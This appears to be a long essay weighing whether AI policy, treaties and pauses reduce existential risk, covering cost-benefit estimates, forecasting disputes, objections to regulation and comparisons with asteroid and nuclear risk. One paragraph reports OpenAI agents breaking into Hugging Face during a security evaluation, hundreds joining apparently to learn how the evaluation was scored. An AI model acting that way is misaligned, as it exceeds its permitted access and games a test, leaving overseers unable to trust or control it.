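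A commenter found the tenfold figure "wild" and expected even a strong international treaty, if it came into force, to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 per cent. The commenter thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and that a pause of a few years is unlikely to rescue a world where it is very hard. Christiano replied that very good policies would produce a longer pause in those worlds, because developers couldn't restart until they had met the conditions. He added that a $10 trillion industry halted for years would put perhaps a thousand times more effort into safety than one making a token attempt. He worried mainly that governments and companies would fail to carry out the policies.

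The earlier comparison between AI and pandemics used invented figures, in which AI carries a 10 per cent risk and some amount of pandemic work removes 0.4 percentage points. On those figures, Christiano's regime would remove nine points if it came into being, so a campaign that made it 4.5 percentage points more likely would match the pandemic work. If the regime cut the risk by only a sixth, as the commenter expected of a treaty, the campaign would have to make it 24 points more likely. People who agree about the politics can therefore still disagree about whether to campaign, because they differ on how much a successful campaign would reduce the risk.

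### What a reduction in risk is worth

The market-failure argument depends partly on the interests of future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave future people out and ask whether Americans alive today should want their government to spend more on prevention. They put a price on small reductions in each citizen's chance of dying, as American agencies already do when they judge road safety and pollution rules.

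They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. This threshold differs from that of an existential catastrophe, since humanity might recover. They mostly borrow their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent is equivalent to a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

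Shulman and Thornley then value a package of measures that they assume would cut the ten-year risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills five billion. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
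2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package costs less than $400 billion, so its benefits exceed its cost. This is true even if the government counts only Americans who are alive now, who would receive about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion. Under less cautious assumptions, including a reduction in risk of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

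This answers part of the public-good problem. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people can still gain more than it spends on protecting everyone, provided the measures are cheap enough. If a measure is too expensive for one country, several can share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would also cut the risk by 0.1 points, which would not be worth the cost for the United States alone but would be for a coalition.

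The reduction of 0.1 points is an assumption, however, and the argument depends on it. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and find it plausible that the package clears it, but admit that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about the policies, and the arithmetic can't support it. Their preferred estimate of half a point is more ambitious than it sounds, because a reduction that size would remove over a quarter of the total ten-year risk.

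Most of the package's spending is on risks other than AI. About $300 billion of its $319.6 billion itemised cost goes to biological measures, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Nuclear measures get up to $10 billion, as do AI safety and governance, whose share is about 3 per cent of the total. Someone who thinks AI policy is useless could reject the AI spending and still accept the rest.

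The biological measures have a second justification that AI spending lacks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad in the past century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that it would be worth up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The biological measures cost slightly less than that. A government can therefore justify paying for them without believing any forecast about an unprecedented event, which it can't do for alignment research.

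Other economists have applied the method to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's income in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Jones's formula for the best level of spending is

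s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, η is how strongly the risk responds to spending, δ is the risk itself and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With low guesses of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. Jones's fuller model gives 15.8 per cent with its central figures, and an average of more than 8 per cent when he varies them at random.

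These sums are enormous, and they depend on η, which measures how well spending reduces AI risk. Jones had no data on this, so he assumed a range. His central case assumes that half of the risk is avoidable, and that spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that avoidable risk. If a year's income would instead remove less than about 15 per cent of it, and his other central figures stay the same, his equation puts the best level of spending at zero. Jones says that low risk combined with ineffective spending would justify no investment.

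*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further. In its model, even a planner who accepts the very low estimate of AI risk that the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, the calculation assumes that this sacrifice eliminates the existential risk completely, and no government has that option.

The economic argument is that a given reduction in risk would be valuable enough to justify a great deal of government spending, even if each dollar did only a little good. It does not establish whether the spending would do any good.

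### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Each of these calculations starts with a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such figures. They accept that giving odds on a unique event is fine in principle, but say nobody has a method for estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe.

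The probability of extinction from AI can't be estimated from records of similar cases, as insurers estimate the risk of a car crash, because there are none. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, for which there is no comparable theory. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least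 100.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except that he never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. He might overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that he was the worse forecaster.

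Their objection is also about legitimacy. They argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a number a forecaster can't explain isn't a reason. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. That burden would be heavy for a rule against releasing models openly, for example, because the rule would take something valuable from many people based on a guess.

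Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended forecasting. She worked at Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, and her main example was the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* was telling readers that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, forecasters on the site put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34 per cent. They had raised it to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that people can usefully forecast an unusual event. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast AI risk, because wars have happened before and this forecast could be checked within weeks.

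Hickman argues more convincingly that Narayanan and Kapoor also need estimates. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. A reader of their essay made a similar complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that do some good if the risk is high.

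Narayanan and Kapoor can appeal to the burden of proof, but others would assign it differently. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation have cited in their support. Sunstein accepts that when a danger is potentially catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Regulators then need less evidence than usual, though they should still choose the cheapest measures that work. On that principle, the lack of a reliable probability is a reason for more caution about AI.

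How much this dispute matters depends on the price of the policy. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The next table shows how large a share of the AI risk that would be on different estimates. (It spreads each risk evenly over time and treats extinction and the death of five billion people as the same event, so the figures are rough.)

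| Estimate of AI risk | Risk per decade | Share that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10% in a century | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| Median AI expert: 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.4% |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 3% |
| One in a million in a century | 0.00001% | More than all of it |

Funding research is a reasonable bet over most of this range, if the research is good. A government can do it without deciding who is right about the odds, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The calculation is very different for a ban on frontier AI, which might cost trillions of dollars in lost growth. Their objection is a serious problem for heavy measures like this, but not for most of the light ones.

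Another of their readers noticed a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To decide on a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy changes the risk. With asteroids, it can start from the risk if nobody acts and then estimate the effect of a deflection mission. AI doesn't have that starting point, because companies already work on making their systems reliable and controllable in order to sell them. The reader concluded that the probabilities were useless. That seems too strong, since a government can still compare a world with a particular rule to one without it. But an estimate of the overall danger doesn't provide that comparison, which the economists had to assume.

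### A law that holds everywhere

Yudkowsky doesn't think the risk can be reduced a little at a time. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly to explain why such attacks are useless as well as wrong. His argument that they are useless also applies to most peaceful attempts to stop one company or one country.

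If Demis Hassabis decided that Google DeepMind, which he runs, was too dangerous to continue, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the leading maker, can't meet demand. No researcher holds an essential secret, and whatever one fails to discover, another will find a few months later. A country can't protect itself by banning data centres, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere.

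For this reason Yudkowsky would regulate superintelligence differently from most products. If a product endangers only its willing customers, he would generally let them and the company decide. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can try different rules, and people can choose where to live. He thinks a treaty is needed for products that kill people on the other side of the planet, and he puts superintelligence in this category.

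He contrasts AI with causes in which effort brings roughly proportional results. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station from opening keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if every other station stays open. But he argues that closing 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody. It wouldn't even give people 5 per cent more time, because research depends on a sequence of discoveries, and a slightly smaller workforce would make them at nearly the same speed.

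The claim that this saves nobody is too strong even if his description of the industry is right, because people can use the extra time. Suppose that closing a twentieth of AI research delays superintelligence by one month, and that governments have a 6 per cent chance each year of agreeing on an effective ban. The extra month then adds about half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. In the invented comparison with pandemics, that would make closing the research slightly better than the pandemic work. Someone who campaigns for a treaty presumably believes that extra time would be useful.

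Yudkowsky says explicitly that international supervision of AI chips would depend on force. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he would want the United States and China to warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He wants governments to announce this in advance so that nobody ever has to use force, because wars have started when one side failed to understand what the other would fight over.

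Yudkowsky answers the objection that such a law would require a world dictatorship by noting that some people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about controlling nuclear weapons. The great powers slowed the spread of those weapons without a world government, even though the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other. This is a fair reply to the claim that international control is impossible. It is less reassuring about a law that has to work everywhere, because nuclear controls didn't stop North Korea, which he says has about 50 bombs. The world has survived those bombs so far, but he thinks it wouldn't survive even one superintelligence built in spite of the law.

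His 2026 position nearly reverses his 2008 position, though he still believes that one defector could ruin everything. He now thinks that people are nowhere near being able to control a superintelligence, so the small team he once preferred could not build a safe system, and the remaining option is a law that binds everyone.

Yudkowsky's essay was among the most popular of the year on the forum where it appeared, yet many people there regard electoral politics as pointless or harmful. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to the essay, asks how they expect governments to adopt his law without a political movement behind it. Political movements usually start with smaller demands than the one they hope to end with.

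### Whether small steps help

A modest law's direct effect on the risk depends largely on whether careful developers are safer than careless ones. Christiano thinks they are, at least if their care includes a willingness to stop. On his view, a law removes part of the danger each time it makes a developer more careful. Yudkowsky doubts that care makes much difference, because even a careful developer doesn't know how to control a superintelligence. According to The Decoder, he told the *New York Times* that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better than others in the industry, but that this made no difference. He said the law should treat all the companies alike.

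The supporter of a ban who reviewed the light rules agreed with Yudkowsky about the goal and still welcomed small laws as preparation. But *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that there is probably no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems, such as job losses, to superintelligence. It also reports that acquaintances in policy spent years raising lesser dangers, such as terrorists using chatbots to make biological weapons, with little success. That experience is evidence against campaigning on a different danger and hoping that officials will later make the connection themselves. It is weaker evidence against small laws that deal openly with the main danger.

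Yudkowsky sees value in some partial measures. He welcomed the limits on chip exports in the proposed national ban on data centres, although the ban would still be only one country's law. His treaty would control chips too. A duty to publish a safety framework does much less to prepare for a treaty, though it may have other merits. A register of large data centres would do more, because a government can't put its AI chips under international supervision without knowing where they are.

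## The case that AI policy makes the risk worse

Critics think a failed AI law could increase the risk from AI, whereas supporters of modest laws mostly see such a failure as wasted effort. A law that makes AI no safer may still take up safety researchers' time, help a less careful country catch up, or leave one government in control of the technology.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which a writer called 1a3orn published in 2023, consists of four short stories about AI regulation going wrong. In one, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company and suspects that its new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks miss. But the regulator is holding up the launch because the model is slightly worse than the last version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone knows the rules are out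 of date, but the company can't launch without approval, so Alice's manager tells her to work on face recognition or lose her job.

In another story, a small laboratory wants computing power for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. The regulator refuses, but easily approves defence contractors and the biggest AI companies, because the forms suit them and they have long-standing contacts in government. In a third, a frightened United States shuts its AI companies down. Researchers move to India and Australia, and within one to four years AI development is back to where it was, but in countries that care less about safety. In the last, a licence requirement for large models wipes out useful open-source AI and leaves three corporations with no competitors.

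1a3orn offered these as patterns rather than predictions, and some are incompatible with each other. The pattern has precedents. For example, American environmental law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable projects.

A reader replied that at least two of the stories are partly true of aircraft manufacturing, and that flying is still probably safer than it would be without heavy regulation. This is a good reply because the stories show only that rules do some harm, and a law raises the risk only if it does more harm than good. For example, if a law wastes half of a safety team's time but makes the company triple the team, the hours spent on real dangers rise by 50%.

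1a3orn answered that people disagree about AI safety far more than they do about flight. Some expect today's kind of model to level off as a harmless tool, and others expect it to kill everyone. A law passed before that disagreement is settled may enshrine the opinions of whoever happened to win a political struggle, or ideas that everybody rejects two years later. Aviation regulators can also learn from crashes, while nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. But these differences matter most for rules that fix technical tests in advance, and less for a duty to report serious accidents, which doesn't depend on any theory of what makes AI safe.

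Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, dismisses the general worry about over-regulation. She thinks too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that badly aimed rules would mostly slow AI down, which she would welcome. That may be right about rules that are a nuisance to everyone, but it doesn't address Alice's case, where the rule slows the safety work.

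### What governments want from AI

Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments have little reason to care about the risk. If so, good drafting won't help much. Like the Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief, he points to national borders and short election cycles, but he adds that politicians gain a great deal from military power. He therefore expects governments to restrict private companies while racing to put AI into their own armed forces and train larger models, perhaps with less skill at safety than the companies have. He compares this to nuclear technology, where governments built enormous arsenals and cracked down on civilian use.

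He also warns that a successful campaign can have the opposite effect to the one its supporters wanted. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, and those laws now obstruct solar and wind farms. AI campaigners saw an early example of this when Sam Altman testified to Congress in May 2023. A senator read out his statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs.

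A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would trust companies instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies take the future into account better than governments do. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This argument works for soil but not for extinction, because a company's share price reflects only what its owners could lose, which is at most their investment, and leaves out what everyone else would lose.

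Another commenter pointed out that governments can work on AI whether or not they regulate it, so military competition is a danger of AI in general. Tabarrok can blame regulation only for the harm it adds, for example by slowing civilian developers while the military carries on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the direction of AI regulation, also expected companies to capture many rules. He compared regulation to surgery, which can go badly but makes sense for a patient who will otherwise die. At a minimum, he wanted to require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and to publish their reasons for believing those systems are safe. Richard Ngo distrusted the surgery argument. He cited Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should try not to break anything,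 because their best hope is that they are wrong. That is a good reason to avoid drastic measures, but a disclosure rule would do very little damage.

### What researchers learn from stronger models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that even a well-run pause would hurt safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on alignment had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Yudkowsky's institute, which led the theoretical work, later said its efforts had failed. Belrose credited the progress since GPT-3 to work on real models, such as training them on people's ratings of their answers. During a pause, she expected research to stall and plausible but false ideas to become orthodoxy, because no experiment would refute them.

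Her critics replied that this kind of training may only teach a model to play a nicer character, and that the old approach's failure doesn't show that the new one works. Halting larger models also doesn't remove the ones that already exist.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident supports Belrose's argument that researchers learn from stronger models, since no experiment on GPT-3 could have shown how hundreds of agents would behave together. But it also showed that the agents were out of control, which is hard to reconcile with her confidence in the progress of alignment.

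If safety research improves as models do, a later pause is more useful than an earlier one. One alignment researcher thought the world would have been better off if GPT-3 had arrived in 2010, because serious research would have started sooner, but by 2023 considered faster progress probably harmful. *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) lists this benefit to safety research among the usual reasons for delaying a pause. Another is that the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing, so nobody should use them up now. The post expresses doubt about all of these reasons.

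### Giving up a lead

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe prevention, objects specifically to a unilateral pause. A country that is well ahead can stop at the most dangerous stage and make its systems safe before a rival catches up. If it pauses early while the rival continues, it uses up its lead before the lead is most useful. In a hypothetical race where the leading country is two years away from dangerous AI and its rival is three years away, a one-year pause now would use up the whole lead.

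| | Leader gets there | Rival gets there | Lead left for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Leader pauses for 6 months, rival carries on | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| Leader pauses for 6 months, rival slows to half speed | Month 30 | Month 39 | 9 months |

If the rival doesn't slow down, it has dangerous AI in month 36 with or without the pause. The pause only moves six months of safety work from the end, when the leader has its best models to study, to the beginning. If the rival slows to half speed, the world gains six early months of safety work and loses three late ones. The pause is then worthwhile if an early month is worth more than half as much as a late one.

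Someone put three scenarios to Shulman in which a unilateral pause would not reduce the time for care.

- The rival overtakes and builds such a commanding lead that it has more time than anyone had before. Shulman thought this possible but less likely.
- The rival feels less need to hurry and pauses too. He gave the same answer.
- The rival slows down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. He saw some truth in this, but still expected the gap to narrow, and expected most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

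The director of PauseAI US, a campaign group, relies on the last of these. She believes an American pause would slow the whole world because competitors would have no frontier research to imitate.

Shulman supports restraint through international agreements, under which governments hold back their own AI companies and reassure each other that they are doing so, and he thinks campaigners should ask for that. He takes the same view of nuclear weapons, where he favours negotiated reductions but wouldn't want NATO to destroy its whole arsenal unilaterally. He warns campaigners against interim goals that make a global agreement only slightly more likely and leave the world much worse off if that agreement never comes.

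The essayist Scott Alexander made a similar argument in autumn 2026 against people who want AI companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doesn't expect one. His fallback is for the companies that care most about alignment to get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead to work on safety, which they can't do if they have already stopped. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that, but expects moderate forms of unilateral stopping to help even with that fallback.

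*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop training frontier models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose at most a few months of its lead, although someone would have to decide what counts as following.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to much the same plan as openly racing for dominance. Each side believes it is the good one, so under a rule that the good side should race, both sides would race. Patell and Guest warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that America's adversaries may take extreme preventive action if they come to see its AI development as a severe enough threat. A large lead helps with safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work and nobody attacks first.

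### Pauses that never end

International agreement would deal with Shulman's objection, but Matthew Barnett worries that it could delay AI for too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary halt, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which he thought was roughly what happened to American nuclear power after 1990.

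Scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on combining DNA from different organisms, but Barnett expected an AI pause to continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe and lifting the pause would become more frightening every year. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so the first developers to resume could make a sudden leap, a problem known as an overhang. He cited estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years and that, at least in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months. If both trends continued through a three-year pause, the same budget would buy about 37 times as much AI at the end.

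The same trends make a long pause hard to enforce. By Barnett's figures, if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling hardware prices would offset the increase within about a decade, and better algorithms would shorten that to about two years. To make the pause last longer, governments would have to stop people from doing and publishing research. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

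Belrose estimated that if governments enforced a global pause, the chance of tyranny would be 30 to 40 per cent, against a 1 to 2 per cent existential risk from failures of alignment. On those estimates, a pause is plainly a bad idea. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a pause makes sense only to someone who puts the risk from misalignment above 30 or 40 per cent, and then only if the pause removes nearly all of that risk. Her main critic objected that the estimate covered both an ordinary treaty with inspectors and a world body with its own army, which is far more dangerous. He also said that nobody was proposing to lift every limit at once, the step that would make the overhang so dangerous.

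AI could also lead to tyranny if there is no pause. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks advanced AI makes tyranny more likely and supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

Returning to the subject in 2026, the economist Robin Hanson argued that attempts to slow big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely, and that the number of countries and companies able to make, buy or rent powerful AI is growing fast. He also saw little reason to expect dramatic gains in people's ability to control AI, which would leave little to gain from waiting. A reader replied that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, many of which they could prevent by applying what researchers already know. Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon, but his conclusion also partly reflects his values, as he would highly value a successful AI civilisation even if it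 contained no people.

Grace finds the fear of an endless pause baffling, since people won't forget about such a valuable technology. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects investors to lose confidence instead. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of money, which would be hard to restart after a pause. That would slow AI down, but not stop it permanently.

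### How long it is worth waiting

Delay also means that people die waiting for the medicine that a safe superintelligence might provide. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or extend their lives to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so it does so for any x below about 97 per cent.

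The fuller model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should launch when another year of waiting would cost as many expected years of life as it saves, which happens when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and P is 18.6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is 8.1 months. From 50 per cent it is 9.4 years, and from 5 per cent there is no reason to wait at all.

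Other versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system, then slows again after a year or so. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it. Belrose's argument also supports this late pause, but a developer with a rival close behind could not take it.

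The main criticism is that these calculations count only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. He had counted them two decades earlier, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

Even for people now alive, the model exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. The table applies his formula to three levels of harm from waiting, each with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year. The last row uses an invented figure. It counts only the danger that something else wipes out humanity first, and assumes that a successful launch would end that danger.

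| Cost of waiting | Rate per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Deaths, at the actual rate | 0.75% | About 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | About 29 years |

The 11-year figure should be somewhat lower, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. Barnett and Kokotajlo used nearly the same death rate in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. Barnett said a one-year pause would have to improve the odds by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, and thought it might. Kokotajlo expected a year's pause at the right moment to improve them by at least ten percentage points.

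Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Five are versions of dangers already described: useless rules, work that moves elsewhere, an overhang, a permanent ban and a drift towards totalitarianism. The others are:

- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it matters.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI work into the military.
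- Nobody heeds the call for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose their credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race.
- Countries sign an agreement and then cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The pause causes a recession, and people become more hostile to one another.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
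- Some campaigners become violent, and opinion polarises.
- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

The campaign alone could cause four of these, even without a pause. Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and notes that even a failed campaign might bring in more money for safety research. One reader called most of the list a caricature and thought the danger of pausing too early had been real in 2023 but was unlikely by 2026.

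### Which policies the objections apply to

None of these mechanisms counts against every kind of AI policy. Tabarrok's comes closest, because a government with bad incentives can misuse almost any power. But a rule that makes companies disclose what their systems can do gives officials very little power to misuse. The drawbacks of campaigning also apply to many kinds of policy, though a request for research grants is unlikely to radicalise anyone.

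Belrose's argument about learning is an objection to early pauses, and so is Bostrom's model unless the risk is high. Shulman's objection applies to a country that is ahead and acts alone. It doesn't apply to an agreement that the country's rivals keep, or to rules that make developers safer without slowing them much. 1a3orn's stories are about badly drafted laws, but 1a3orn expects bad drafting to be normal. If that is right, the objection covers most of the laws that legislatures will pass.

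Careful drafting and international agreement don't remove the danger of tyranny and may add to it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down, but one of his central worries is that many international schemes would concentrate power. A simple halt is the easiest to design. If countries also want to continue safety research together and approve new systems once they are safe enough, they may have to share their algorithms and do more of the work in one place. He still thinks the effort is worthwhile, because giving up on it would mean dying in any world where survival requires restraint.

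This is awkward for supporters of a worldwide ban. A ban meets the demand for a legible standard better than other policies do, and it avoids the problem of the lost lead, but it is also the policy most likely to need the kind of government that Barnett and Belrose fear.

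## What policy has done about other existential risks, and how AI differs

Governments can handle the risk from asteroids and can partly handle the risk from nuclear weapons. They are least able to handle engineered pathogens, the risk most like AI. Sceptics of AI policy usually assume that governments can handle the other existential risks.

### Asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide would cause damage worldwide if it hit the Earth. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 of them in nearby orbits and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so astronomers have found about 95 per cent. NASA set out in 1998, at the urging of Congress, to find 90 per cent within ten years, and reached that target only a few years late.

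Surveys reduce the risk from asteroids by showing which ones will miss the Earth, not by moving them. If the 50 undiscovered large asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth than the others seemed before they were tracked, the danger from large asteroids is now about a twentieth of what people had to assume. Governments deserve nearly all the credit, because they paid for most of the search and no company had a reason to. How much they achieved is more debatable, since natural risks were probably small to begin with, as Beckstead and Ord argued.

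NASA has been less successful at finding smaller asteroids. It knows of 11,373 wider than 140 metres and estimates that another 14,000 remain undiscovered, so it has found about 45 per cent. Congress had told it to find 90 per cent by 2020. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the share found at about 30 per cent for asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide. An asteroid this size could devastate a region but wouldn't end civilisation.

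Governments have also tested a way to push an asteroid aside. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, at 14,000 miles an hour and shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. The test showed that an impact can change an asteroid's orbit, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no deflection system is ready for use. Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. An asteroid one kilometre wide and equally dense would have roughly 240 times the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by about 1/240 as much. Deflecting it would take a much bigger push or many years of warning.

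### Nuclear arsenals

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). By January 2026 it had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons.

Officials often credit recent arms control agreements for the fall in nuclear warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of it happened in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War left both sides with much less use for their warheads, and it is hard to say how many they would have scrapped without treaties. Some of the largest cuts involved no formal agreement or inspections. In 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons.

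The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use has been rising since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts it at 9,745, up 5 per cent from that low. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and SIPRI estimates it at 620 warheads.

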